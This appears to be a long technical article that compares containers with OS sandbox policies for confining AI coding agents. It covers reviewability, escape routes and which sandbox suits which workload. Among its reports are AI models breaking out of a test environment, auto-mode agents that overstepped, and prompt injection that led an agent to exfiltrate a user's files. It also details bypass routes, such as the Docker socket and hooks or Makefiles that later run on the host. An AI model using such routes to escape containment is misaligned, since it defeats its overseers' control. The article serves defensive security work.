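Both lines are valid, and people use mounts like these every day. A reader has to know what Ana keeps in her home directory to see that the second is dangerous. The second mount repeats the mistake of letting her tests read all of `.config` when they needed one file. An unnecessary mount also causes no error, so nothing prompts Ana to remove it, as with the old network rule in her profile.

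Like the errors in tools that generate policies, the runc flaws arose because the software relied on a path that someone else could control, and one mistake affected everyone who used the software. Sarai describes the runc errors as "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and they survived for years in one of the most widely used container runtimes. Under ordinary Docker, runc also runs with root's rights, while bubblewrap normally runs with only the user's. That difference matters most on a shared server.

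The runc flaws were harder to exploit than Codex's mistake about the workspace. Any command the agent ran could benefit from Codex's mistake, because the model supplied the directory, whereas an attacker could use the runc flaws only by influencing the image or how the container started. If Ana builds the image herself and a separate program starts the container with fixed options, an agent inside has little chance to do either. She loses much of that protection if she lets the agent write Dockerfiles and build them on the host.

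## What a reviewer can check

Before Ana leaves an agent running unattended, she might ask a colleague to check its sandbox. The colleague may want to read the configuration, predict what it will allow, confirm that it is in force, or find out afterwards what the agent tried to do. People use "auditable" for all four, but a sandbox can make one easy and another very hard.

### Reading the configuration

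Ana's hardened run command is ten lines long. She can keep the same settings in a Compose file, which Docker reads when it starts the container:

```
services:
  agent:
    image: agent-image
    command: python /workspace/task.py
    network_mode: none
    read_only: true
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    pids_limit: 100
    user: "1000:1000"
    tmpfs: ["/tmp:size=100m"]
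    volumes:
      - /home/ana/project:/workspace
```

Someone who knows Docker can read these container settings in a couple of minutes. Docker Bench for Security, a free script, can also check for containers that run in privileged mode, share the host's network or mount sensitive system directories. Such tools detect only the settings their developers listed, and they can't identify which of Ana's folders hold passwords.

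Real Seatbelt profiles are far longer. Chromium's *common.sb* (2017) holds the rules that the browser's sandboxed Mac processes share, and its *renderer.sb* (2017) adds rules for the process that displays web pages. NCC Group, a security company, printed Claude Code's profile in the appendix to a white paper on coding agents. The Codex-derived code on docs.rs generates a profile from the user's settings.

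| What there is to read | Length |
|---|---|
| Ana's hardened `docker run` command | 10 lines |
| Chromium's shared profile | 330 lines |
| Chromium's additions for displaying web pages | 100 lines |
| Claude Code's profile, as NCC Group printed it | about 20 pages |
| The main file of the profile generator on docs.rs | 745 lines |

Some of this length helps the reviewer. Chromium's developers explain many of their rules in comments and often give a bug number. For example, they let every process read the system's list of users, and note that the list no longer contains password hashes. At the end they deny access to one service that the profile already blocks, only to explain why it is blocked. They also left a reminder to tighten the rules on process information, which shows a reviewer where the work is unfinished. More than 40 lines each let a process read one detail of the system, such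 as the number of processors, and these are tedious to check but probably matter little.

The table makes Docker look easier to check than it is, because Ana's ten lines rely on rules and code that she never sees. A reviewer who wanted to check everything would also have to read Docker's seccomp filter, the daemon and runc. Debian's *Source Package* lists runc's compressed source code at about 508 kB, and runc also needs several Go libraries. By comparison, Debian counts only 4,545 lines of C in Bubblewrap 0.11.1, which one programmer could read in a few days.

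Users of Codex and Claude Code can read the product's settings at least as quickly as a Compose file. The larger difference is in the code they have to trust.

A reviewer may need to read more than one settings file. Claude Code combines the path lists from company, user and project settings, so a directory that is read-only in one file may be writable because of another. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026) found five places from which Codex loads its configuration. Docker Compose can also merge several files, but `docker compose config` prints the combined result.

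A printed policy can be incomplete. AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)*, a guide to an agent sandbox, describes a command that prints the final policy without the system paths that stay readable by default.

### Predicting the effect

A reviewer can fairly easily predict which files a command in a container can read, because they are all in the image or the mounts. The reviewer still has to find out what the image contains, and some options have side effects. For example, `SYS_ADMIN` loosens the seccomp filter. But the reviewer doesn't have to work through a list of rules to find out whether Ana's SSH keys are safe.

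In a Seatbelt profile, the order of the rules matters. Suppose that Ana writes:

```
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/.ssh"))
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana"))
```

The later rule overrides the earlier one, so a command can read her keys unless she swaps the two lines. Developers also use this on purpose. jmmv.dev (2019) shows a profile from the build tool Bazel in which a later rule allows part of what an earlier one denied. In Claude Code's settings, `allowRead` overrides `denyRead` regardless of order, so a reviewer who checks both the settings and the profile has to remember two conventions.

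Even `(deny default)` doesn't deny quite everything, and a reviewer can't learn the exceptions from the line itself. In an older version of its profile for WebKit, the engine behind Safari, Apple notes that macOS allows requests for process information by default, and adds a separate rule to deny them. Chromium's profile for displaying web pages begins with extra denials for a similar reason.

SBPL is also a programming language. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), a developer's account of how Seatbelt works, describes SBPL as a dialect of Scheme with conditions, loops and macros, and counts around 90 kinds of filter that a rule can use. Chromium's shared profile takes 15 parameters, including the macOS version and the browser's location, so the same text can produce different rules on different machines.

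Experts get these predictions wrong too. When Agent Safehouse examined Codex in February 2026, the profile used `subpath` to protect `.codex`, which looks sufficient. But according to a comment in the later code on docs.rs, `subpath` alone still let a command create the protected directory if it didn't exist yet. A reviewer could have read and understood the February rule and still missed this gap. The later code closes it by adding a `literal` rule for the directory itself.

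An operating system update can also change the effect of an unedited profile. In the forum post *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a Cursor user reports that every command run through `zsh`, the standard Mac shell, failed without an error message. On the new system, `zsh` tried to read several hardware details at startup that the profile didn't allow it to read. Another shell, `bash`, worked under the same profile. This failure was safe because the sandbox blocked too much, but it was no easier to predict.

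Linux has better tools for this kind of question. On a machine with SELinux, a reviewer can search the whole policy for a particular permission:

```
sesearch --allow -s container_t -t user_home_t -c file -p read
```

This lists any rule that allows a process with the usual container label to read files with the usual home-directory label. Another tool, `seccomp-tools`, turns a compiled seccomp filter back into readable rules and can show what the filter would do with a given system call. For Seatbelt, Deshotels and colleagues had to decompile Apple's profile and build their own search before they could run similar checks.

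A reviewer who predicts correctly may still not know whether they have found a mistake. Alex Plaskett, who wrote the white paper, wanted to separate behaviour that vendors intend from real vulnerabilities because the difference had often been unclear (Mitchell, 2026, *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*). For instance, OpenAI and Cursor classed access to the Docker daemon differently.

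### Apple's deprecated sandbox

Codex starts its Mac sandbox with `sandbox-exec`, a command that still works but that Apple has deprecated. The manual page, *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)*, directs developers instead to the App Sandbox, a ready-made policy for Mac apps. *Sandboxing on macOS* describes that policy as too inflexible for many large applications. It suits a coding agent even less, because the agent has to run whatever tools the user has installed.

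According to jmmv.dev, at least two major versions of macOS had already carried the warning by 2019. Apple still uses the underlying system to confine its own software, so it is unlikely to remove Seatbelt, but it could stop other developers from using it.

Apple also doesn't support the profiles that other developers write. In *Restricting child process sandbox*, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, wrote, "We don't support custom sandboxes at all." The profile format has no public documentation, so reviewers rely on other people's experiments, Apple's own profiles and error messages. In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, developers who generate very long profiles for software builds report that some profiles exceeded a length limit of 65,535 and others crashed sandbox-exec.

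Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw, argued that people who aren't macOS experts are liable to make mistakes when they use a sandbox like this. Another commenter replied that Apple does document its preferred method, and that SBPL attracts Unix programmers because it looks simpler than it is. Both points count against a hand-written Seatbelt profile, but much less against bubblewrap and Landlock, which have public documentation and open code.

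In 2026, Apple dropped one of the old system's ready-made profiles from its newest development kit. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, relied on that profile. Janiyan (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, reported that OpenSSH no longer compiled with its Mac sandbox, though it did compile with the sandbox turned off. According to the manual, macOS will kill programs built with the new kit if they try to use one of these profiles.

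Codex and Claude Code supply their own profiles, so this change doesn't directly break them. But a reviewer who approves a Seatbelt policy today can't assume it will work on next year's Macs.

### Confirming that the sandbox is in force

A reviewer may read a correct configuration for a sandbox that isn't running. In an example from the same OpenSSH discussion, the document viewer mandoc checked for Apple's sandbox at compile time and left the sandbox out if the feature was missing. Its developer, Schwarze (2026, *sandbox-darwin.c*), deleted the Mac sandbox code entirely, worried that users would see security code written for their system, miss that it was inactive, and get "a false sense of security".

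For a container, Docker can report the settings it actually used:

```
docker inspect agent-box
```

This prints a long description of the container called `agent-box`. For Ana's hardened container, it would include these lines:

```
"NetworkMode": "none",
"Privileged": false,
"CapDrop": ["ALL"],
"ReadonlyRootfs": true,
```

The output also lists the mounts, including any that a script or another tool added. The reviewer has to run the command before the script ends, because Ana's `--rm` option makes Docker delete the container at that point.

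The Linux kernel offers a second check that doesn't depend on Docker's records. Inside the container, the reviewer can run:

```
grep -E 'CapEff|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp:' /proc/self/status
```

With Ana's settings, the result should look like this:

```
CapEff:     0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs: 1
Seccomp:    2
```

The zeros mean the process has no capabilities. The `1` means it can't gain new privileges, and the `2` means a seccomp filter is active, but the output doesn't show which rules the filter contains. The same command works inside bubblewrap, so on Linux a reviewer can check this part of either kind of sandbox equally well.

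The policy a process runs under is harder to see on a Mac. Mozilla's *Sandbox/Mac/Debugging*, a guide for Firefox developers, explains how to extract the policy's text with a debugger, but few reviewers will do that for every agent. A company can instead require a program to run under a profile it chooses. North Pole Security's *Sandbox Rules* describes a tool that lets a program start only through a launcher, which applies a Seatbelt profile that the company manages centrally.

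Anyone can also try something that the sandbox should block. Trail of Bits suggests trying to read the user's SSH key with a command run under the profile, which should fail with "Operation not permitted". In Ana's container, the same test should give "No such file or directory". A fake key is safer in case the sandbox fails. One blocked read shows that some policy is active but provides little evidence about the network or the Git hooks, so each important rule needs its own test.

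These tests are cheap and don't require anyone to understand SBPL.

### Finding out what the agent tried

An agent's own log usually lists the commands it ran but may not record what they did. NVIDIA points out that an agent can inspect a command before it starts but can't see what the process does afterwards. For example, the log may contain only `make test`, even if the tests start dozens of other programs.

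Seatbelt does better here because macOS, by default, writes a message to the system log when a process breaks a rule. Apple's *Discovering and diagnosing App Sandbox violations* explains how to find these messages in the Console app. However, a profile can turn this logging off, and Chromium's has a setting that does so.

Linux often leaves no record of a sandbox violation. The guide, vx's *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts*, describes a tool that runs tasks under Anthropic's sandbox-runtime. On a Mac, the tool collects violations from the system log and marks the task as failed. On Linux, bubblewrap hides a forbidden file, so a program that tries to access it gets the ordinary error for a missing file. If the program ignores that error, nobody learns that it tried to access the file.

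Containers have the same weakness because they hide files in the same way. An agent could search for Ana's SSH keys repeatedly without leaving any sign in Docker's logs, unless the program printed its errors. AppArmor and SELinux normally record what they block, but Docker's seccomp filter only returns an error. An operator can add an audit tool that watches system calls on the host, and an egress proxy can record attempted connections. Docker's *Policies* explains that Docker Sandboxes, for example, sends web traffic through a proxy on the host that checks every request.

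Even a complete record of blocked actions would leave out the attacks that worked. If the policy lets a command read Ana's cloud credentials, the sandbox logs no violation when the command reads them. Anthropic similarly points out that when planted text steers an agent into sending out data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

### Anthropic's weakest-layer argument

Reviewers can gain confidence in a sandbox by reading it, but Anthropic gives more weight to how long attackers have been trying to break each part. It calls "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself" the oldest lesson in security. gVisor and seccomp faced skilled attackers long before anyone built AI agents, so when Anthropic prepared the sandbox for claude.ai, its reviewers concentrated on the newer parts its engineers had written around them. Anthropic says the standard parts held across its products,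 but its own proxy failed.

This supports using Docker's maintained defaults instead of a new seccomp filter. It also counts against a hand-written policy, because few attackers have tested a profile written for one agent, even if many have tested Seatbelt itself. But it doesn't simply favour containers, because the mounts, the firewall script and the program that starts the container may all be new, and Claude Code's sandbox also relies on established operating system features.

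Anthropic's evidence is also limited because it covers only a small number of incidents in its own products and doesn't include how much effort attackers put into each layer. They may have attacked the proxy because it was the easiest target, which would fit the argument, or because the standard parts had nothing to do with the data they wanted. The runc flaws of 2025 also showed that a component's age doesn't guarantee its security.

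The main counterweight is that sandbox-runtime is open source. Anthropic says it published the code so that others could audit the boundary. The code is small enough to read, and outsiders do read it. Grida's guide to confining agents, *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, bases its advice on a release that Grida's team audited. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an outside developer reported the empty-list error, which users of a closed product would have had to find by testing.

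That example also shows the limits of openness, since Anthropic had already released the faulty code by the time someone reported the fault. Even a small program can be hard to review if it is part of a complicated arrangement. Sakkinen presents Landstrip, a single-program alternative that accepts the same kind of policy file, as a way to avoid a "confusing to audit topology".

Good documentation helps people who will never read the code. In May 2026, Willison complained that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes as an exception.

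Anthropic's practice of leaving the established parts alone and spending the time on whatever is new seems sensible for a reviewer with limited time. The new parts of Ana's container are the mounts and the network settings, while every rule in a hand-written policy is new.

### What security software on the host can see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor what Claude did inside its virtual machine. The isolation that kept Claude away from the host also kept the software out, so the software could detect that a virtual machine was running, but not which programs ran inside it or which files they opened.

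Anthropic's current workaround lets administrators export event logs from Cowork. They get the logs only after the events, so they can't watch an attack as it happens or rely on their usual software to stop it. Some companies must also prove that they monitor every employee's computer, and an export may not satisfy that requirement.

An ordinary Linux container has less of this problem because its processes run on the host's kernel, so security software on the host can detect when they start, open files or make connections. The software does have to account for containers, because a file that appears as `/workspace/task.py` inside has a different path outside, and a process that appears to be root may have very few privileges.

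On a Mac or a Windows PC, Docker Desktop's virtual machine hides containers from the host much as Cowork's hides Claude. gVisor hides less than these virtual machines do. From the host, a reviewer can see gVisor and the requests it makes, but not the system calls that gVisor answers itself.

A command run under Seatbelt or bubblewrap is an ordinary process on the host, so existing security software can monitor it without a special export. For a company that already monitors its laptops, this is one of the better arguments for an OS sandbox policy. However, malicious activity becomes harder to detect, because thousands of harmless agent commands appear alongside the employee's own, and many of them look unusual.

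### Planting errors for reviewers to find

There seems to be no study of whether reviewers find mistakes more often in container settings or in sandbox policies. Researchers could measure this by planting errors with the same effect in both:

| Effect of the error | Container | Hand-written Seatbelt policy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the user's passwords. | A mount covers the home directory. | A read rule covers the home directory. |
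| The agent can change Git hooks. | The read-only mount for `.git` is missing. | A later rule overrides the one that protects `.git`. |
| The agent can send data anywhere. | The line that closes the network is missing. | An old rule still allows outgoing connections. |
| Commands run without the intended protection. | A second Compose file turns on privileged mode. | The start script runs the command directly if the sandbox fails. |

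Each reviewer would check a mixture of faulty and correct configurations without knowing which were which. The researchers would count the errors found, the false alarms and the time taken. As in the proposed experiment on writing policies, the participants should include specialists and ordinary developers, some of them with help from an AI model. A third set of configurations could use the settings of a product such as Codex.

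Half of the reviewers should only read the files, while the others could also start the sandbox, run tests and read its logs. If the second group found nearly every error in both forms, a profile's length would matter much less than whether anyone had tested it.

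## Failures that neither choice prevents

Even if a reviewer found no mistake in Ana's container or her policy, the agent could still do harm. It might edit a project file that another program later runs, get a more powerful program on the same machine to act for it, or send data to a site that Ana has approved. In each case the sandbox enforces its rules correctly, so these failures are weak evidence against containers or OS sandbox policies, though one of the two often limits the damage better.

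### Project files that other programs run

A coding agent has to write in the project, and many of the files there are instructions for other programs. Docker's *Isolation layers*, a guide to Docker Sandboxes, lists several kinds that can run code during ordinary work:

| Files | When their code can run |
|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git/hooks/` | When someone commits or pushes |
| `Makefile`, scripts in `package.json` | When someone builds the project or installs its libraries |
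| `.vscode/tasks.json` | When someone opens the project in a code editor |
| `.github/workflows/` | When someone pushes to the shared repository |
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | When a coding agent starts or runs a hook |

Suppose Ana's agent, inside her hardened container, changes the project's `Makefile`. The new commands can do little there, but when Ana later types `make test` in her usual terminal, they run on the host with all her permissions. The bind mount has delivered the agent's changes as intended, so nothing has escaped from the container. A Seatbelt or bubblewrap policy that lets the agent write in the project has the same weakness, as does a microVM with a writable project folder. Docker warns its own users about this risk.

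Most of Pillar Security's July 2026 series is about this problem. Over several months, Cohen and colleagues found seven ways past the boundaries of four coding agents, and sorted them into four types of failure:

- default-allow policies that miss a dangerous operation;
- project settings that are really code;
- lists of "safe" commands that check only a command's name;
- powerful local services that run outside the sandbox.

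| Product | Mistake | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The Seatbelt profile allowed by default. | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity. |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Sandboxed commands could reach the Docker daemon. | Only Cursor treated it as a flaw to fix. |
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a Python interpreter that the agent could change. | Cursor fixed it. |
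| Cursor | A rule protected Git's settings only in their usual place. | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0. |
| Codex | A list of safe commands ignored their options. | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward. |
| Cursor | Cursor ran hooks from a settings file in the workspace, outside the sandbox. | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0. |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent could write. | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity. |

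Four of the seven involve project files: three in Cursor and the task file in Antigravity. Pillar didn't test these agents in containers, but a container with a writable project mount probably wouldn't have prevented those four if the user kept the same editor and extensions on the host. A container would have helped against Antigravity's default-allow profile, because that flaw depended on macOS services that a Linux container can't use.

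Accounts of the vendors' responses differ. Pillar's summary marks the Docker finding as fixed, but links only to Cursor's security notice. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reports that OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number, the usual label for a published flaw. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors had patched their products and that Google had not patched Antigravity. These two claims can't both be right, because the four products come from three companies, including Google.

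Policies can protect some of these files, and those of Codex and Claude Code do so by default. If a project's `.git` points to another directory, Codex protects that directory too. A plain Docker mount protects none of these files unless Ana adds read-only mounts. But policies can't protect everything in the table, because an agent often has good reason to edit a `Makefile` or a test.

If Ana also builds, tests and commits inside a dev container, the changed files run with the container's access instead of her own. She loses that protection whenever she runs something from the project in a terminal on the host.

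A project can also be dangerous before the agent writes anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings, including any hooks, before it showed the trust prompt. The fix was to wait until the user accepts before reading them. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also override a user's personal setting that forbade commands to retry outside the sandbox.

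Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover hooks, but a container or sandbox-runtime around the whole agent would have limited the damage.

Some files affect only the agent, but do so repeatedly. Claude Code reads standing instructions from `CLAUDE.md` at the start of each session, so anyone who plants instructions there can influence every later session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions. Deleting the container doesn't remove the planted instructions if the file is in a mounted project.

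### Reviewing a copy before it reaches the project

Docker Sandboxes has a clone mode that works much like Winninger's setup, in which the agent changes only its own copy of the project:

1. Docker mounts Ana's repository read-only in the microVM.
2. The agent works in a private clone inside the microVM and commits its changes there.
3. Docker adds the clone to Ana's repository as a remote, which is a source from which Git can fetch commits.
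4. Ana fetches the agent's branch, reads the changes and merges the ones she wants.

If the sandbox is called `ana` and the agent's branch is `new-tests`, the last step could begin like this:

```
git fetch sandbox-ana
git diff main...sandbox-ana/new-tests
```

The first command downloads the commits without changing the files Ana is working on, and the second shows what the agent changed. Git doesn't copy hooks when it fetches a branch, so the agent can't add one to Ana's repository this way. With a writable mount, the agent could add one, and `git diff` wouldn't show it because hooks aren't part of the project's history. Docker tells people who use a writable mount to check the hooks directory separately.

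Clone mode also protects files outside the project that are hard-linked into it. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so with a writable mount, the agent can change the outside file by editing the linked file in the project. Docker's file rules don't prevent this because they check only the path in the project.

Clone mode prevents the agent from changing the original project, but the agent can still read every file in the repository, including a `.env` file that Git ignores. Ana also has to review the build files and editor settings as carefully as the program. Docker recommends treating the result like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, and OpenAI recommends reviewing Codex's work like any other pull request. Ana may not read a long set of changes carefully, but she can take her time over it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts her work.

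Reviewing changes in a separate copy works with either a container or a policy. Ana could give Codex a separate clone on the host as its workspace, and the policy would stop commands from writing to her original. Sandlock's option to hold back file changes has a similar effect. Using a separate copy with a review probably reduces this risk more than switching between a policy and a container.

Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in `docker cp`, which copies files from a container to the user's machine. Docker checked one version of a path and then used another, so a malicious container could make the command write outside the folder the user chose. The command wrote with the user's rights, or with root's if the user ran it through `sudo`. The matching command in Docker Sandboxes had the same flaw, even though the agent ran in a microVM.

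Imperva reported the problem in April 2026. Docker fixed it in Docker Sandboxes 0.38.0 on 6 August and in Docker Desktop 4.86.0 on 10 August. People who run Docker without Docker Desktop need version 29.7.2 or later. For anyone who can't update yet, Imperva suggests stopping the container before copying and never copying as root. Clone mode fetches commits through Git, so Ana doesn't need the copy command for source code, but she might still use it for logs or finished programs.

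### Local services with more power than the agent

A developer's computer runs many background services, and some can do things that the agent may not. The Docker daemon is particularly dangerous. On Linux, a program that can use its socket normally has effective root access to the host, because it can start a container with any host directory mounted. On a Mac, the program can mount the folders shared with Docker's virtual machine, which may include the user's whole home directory.

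Suppose an agent runs on the host under a policy that lets it write only to its project. If the policy also allows access to the Docker socket, the agent's commands can use the Docker daemon to change files elsewhere, because the kernel applies the policy to the commands but not to the daemon. A profile that starts with `(deny default)` has the same problem if one of its rules allows access to the socket.

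Codex blocks local sockets by default, as does Claude Code on a Mac. Anthropic warns that allowing the Docker socket effectively gives commands access to the host. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block local sockets. Without the filter, the sandbox still restricts files and network traffic, but a command may be able to reach the Docker daemon.

Now suppose that the agent runs in Ana's hardened container, and she adds this option so that it can build images:

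```
-v /var/run/docker.sock:/var/run/docker.sock
```

If a container mounts the Docker socket and the program inside has permission to use it, the container's other options no longer protect the host. `--cap-drop ALL` and `--network none` apply only to that container, and the daemon will start others with whatever settings a request contains. Adding `:ro` to the mount doesn't help either, because it stops the program from replacing the socket but not from sending requests through it. Rootless Docker limits the daemon to the rights of the user who runs it.

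A plain container is safer by default because it has no Docker socket until someone mounts one, while a policy has to block a socket that already exists on the machine. But other software can add the socket without the user noticing. As AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains, the agent sandbox tool ai-jail passed it through automatically until July 2026, when its developer made this optional and added a warning.

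Many agents need Docker, for instance to start a test database. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent its own Docker daemon inside the microVM, so the agent can build images and start containers without access to the host's daemon. This seems clearly better than mounting the host's socket. However, the microVM doesn't isolate local MCP servers that the user connects through Docker's gateway. These servers run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's daemon.

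Docker commands in Claude Code are usually run outside the sandbox, which also needs care. Docker Compose reads its instructions from a file that is normally in the project. If a user has listed `docker compose *` as an exception, Claude can write that file inside the sandbox and then run it outside. Claude Code's permission rules still apply to the command, but someone who reads only `docker compose up` can't tell what it will do. Anthropic recommends keeping such exceptions narrow and using them only for tools that can't work inside the sandbox.

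The SSH agent creates a smaller version of the same problem. This program (unrelated to AI agents) holds a user's private keys and uses them to log in to other machines on request. Docker Sandboxes makes it available inside the microVM by default. Code there can't copy Ana's key, but it can use the key through the SSH agent to log in or sign data while the connection is open. This may put the machines that accept her key at risk, unless the network rules keep the code from reaching them.

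Someone choosing a sandbox therefore needs to know which local services a command can use and what those services can do. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking vendors about this. Their examples of such services also include package managers, cloud command-line tools and local databases.

### Approved sites that accept private data

Claude Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service, so its network rules have to allow connections to `api.anthropic.com`. That address also accepts file uploads. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's egress proxy let the files through because the address was approved.

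Cowork's virtual machine didn't prevent the theft, because the stolen files were in the folder that the user had shared with it. A container or a default-deny policy that allowed access to the same files and connections to the same address would have failed in the same way.

Because of this flaw, Anthropic now treats each entry on its allowlist as a grant of everything the address offers, rather than as a safe destination. Ana might approve `github.com` so the agent can download a library, but GitHub also lets people upload files to their own accounts. The public registry for JavaScript packages likewise accepts packages from anyone with an account.

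Anthropic fixed the Cowork flaw with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads traffic to its API:

1. When Cowork starts a session, the virtual machine receives its own session token.
2. The proxy checks the token on each request to Anthropic's API.
3. It passes requests that carry the machine's token and rejects those that use another account's key.
4. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

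The proxy is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gained root access in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

The fix works well for Anthropic because it runs the service and knows which account each session should use. Ana has no such control over GitHub. In Claude Code, she can hide her GitHub token from commands so they can't steal it, but they could still upload her files with someone else's token. To prevent that, she would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks the account, or a rule like Sandlock's that allows downloads from a site but not uploads.

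Filtering by domain name is also weak because the address behind a name can change. Neither a sandbox policy nor a container solves this by itself. Codex's proxy checks for names that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk. OpenAI also describes the firewall in its example dev container as a starting point and tells people who rely on it to add protection against address changes.

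An approved server can also pass data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data leave through an approved server. Vercel had no patch for it in mid-October, though the researchers had seen no sign that anyone had exploited it.

Companies can approve fewer sites by having agents download packages from an internal server, but that server then becomes part of the boundary. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment through a flaw in such a server and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*. OpenAI's plan of action, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, includes new network and access protections across its research systems.

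Once Ana approves a site, the choice between a container and a policy matters less than which files the agent can read while the connection is open. She can shorten the time it is open by installing packages first and then closing the network, as Codex cloud does.

Approved connections also bring in text, and any page the agent reads may contain a prompt injection. By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

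## Which is safer for which agent workload

A developer who watches an agent edit one project needs a different sandbox from a company that runs strangers' programs on shared servers. Going by how each kind of sandbox has failed, these look like the safer choices:

| Workload | Safer choice | Setting that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised agent on a developer's checkout | The agent's built-in OS sandbox policy | Commands can't read the home directory outside the project |
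| The same agent left unattended | A container around the whole agent | The network allows a few sites and blocks the rest without asking |
| An agent reviewing an unknown repository | A disposable microVM | It holds no passwords |
| A build server | A new container for each job | The agent's job has no publishing keys |
| An evaluation of a highly capable model | A virtual machine on a disconnected computer | There is no route out, even through an internal server |
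| A service running many customers' code | gVisor or a microVM | Customers never share a sandbox |
| Work that needs macOS tools | A maintained Seatbelt policy | Commands can't read the home directory outside the project |
| Work that needs a GPU | A hardened container | It gets the GPU without privileged mode |

### A supervised agent on a developer's checkout

The most likely threat to Ana's passwords and unrelated work is an agent that makes a mistake or follows planted instructions. The sandbox built into Codex or Claude Code suits this work because it runs her own tools and blocks unapproved connections. By default, it lets commands read nearly everything in her home directory, and this is the setting she most needs to change.

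NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks the rules differently. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group of security testers, considers it mandatory to limit network connections, writes outside the workspace, and changes to configuration files. It only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. That order makes sense while the network rule holds, since a password that can't leave the machine does little harm. But Ana will probably approve more sites over time, and blocking reads of her home directory protects her if she approves an unsafe one.

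NVIDIA also wants users to approve an exception each time it is needed, because a saved approval could help a later attack. But in Anthropic's experiment, people refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. NVIDIA's other suggestion, a narrow list of allowed sites, seems more useful because it reduces the number of prompts.

A built-in sandbox is the wrong choice if it regularly interrupts work. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* describes a developer who keeps Go build caches outside the project. The developer found that the agents' built-in sandboxes broke often and were hard to configure, and switched to nono, an open-source tool that applies one policy to any agent. If Ana regularly has to run commands outside the sandbox, or her project already has a working dev container, she should use a container.

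### The same agent left unattended

When Ana leaves, nobody can refuse a strange request or notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. The hooks and helper programs that run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox also become more dangerous. She can put the whole agent in a container or run it under sandbox-runtime. Anthropic accepts either, but two details favour the container on Linux.

Claude Code has to write to its own settings directory, `~/.claude`, so a sandbox-runtime policy must allow those writes. If a command plants a hook there, the hook could run without a sandbox the next time Ana starts Claude Code. Anthropic tells users to add rules that protect the dangerous files in that directory. A container has its own copy of the directory unless Ana mounts hers.

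On Linux, sandbox-runtime also sets its list of protected files at startup. If the agent downloads another repository later, that repository's Git hooks are unprotected. On a Mac, the sandbox checks each write as it happens, so it covers new repositories too.

Anthropic is less strict about auto mode, where it calls isolation an extra layer rather than a requirement. But in Anthropic's own test, the mode's automated reviewer missed some agents that overstepped, so an agent running all night in auto mode seems to need a sandbox just as much.

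A container doesn't limit what an agent can do with a password someone has given it. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) makes this point about microVMs as well and describes a newer nono feature that gives each tool call its own limited permissions.

If the agent has to use Mac tools, sandbox-runtime is the better choice. If it will run overnight reading web pages and bug reports from strangers, Ana should consider a virtual machine. Winninger runs a personal coding agent in one, using a 100-line launch script and a proxy that allows only a few sites, and reports limited friction. Claude Code's cloud sessions are another option. They run in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside it.

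### An agent reviewing an unknown repository

Suppose that Ana wants an agent to check a library before she uses it. The library may contain prompt injections or malicious build scripts.

Podala Narasimha describes a rule that Willison popularised and Meta later formalised. Serious harm usually requires a session that combines untrusted input, access to private data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one of the three greatly limits the damage. An unknown repository is untrusted input, so Ana has to remove one of the other two. Private data is the easiest to leave out, because the review doesn't need it.

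A disposable microVM with a copy of the repository and no passwords meets this rule, and its separate kernel helps protect the host if the library contains a kernel exploit. The agent still has to log in to its model service, so SideKernel runs a proxy on the host that adds the login to requests after they leave the microVM.

Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes a different approach, developed by the company Prime Radiant. The agent runs on the host, but every command it issues runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and sites the user allows. The company released three prototypes, which use WebAssembly (a format for running programs inside another program), Apple's container software and a virtual machine. The login never has to enter the sandbox, but the agent reads the hidden instructions outside it and could use any other tools it has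 to act on them there. For a repository that may be hostile, keeping the whole agent inside the sandbox seems safer.

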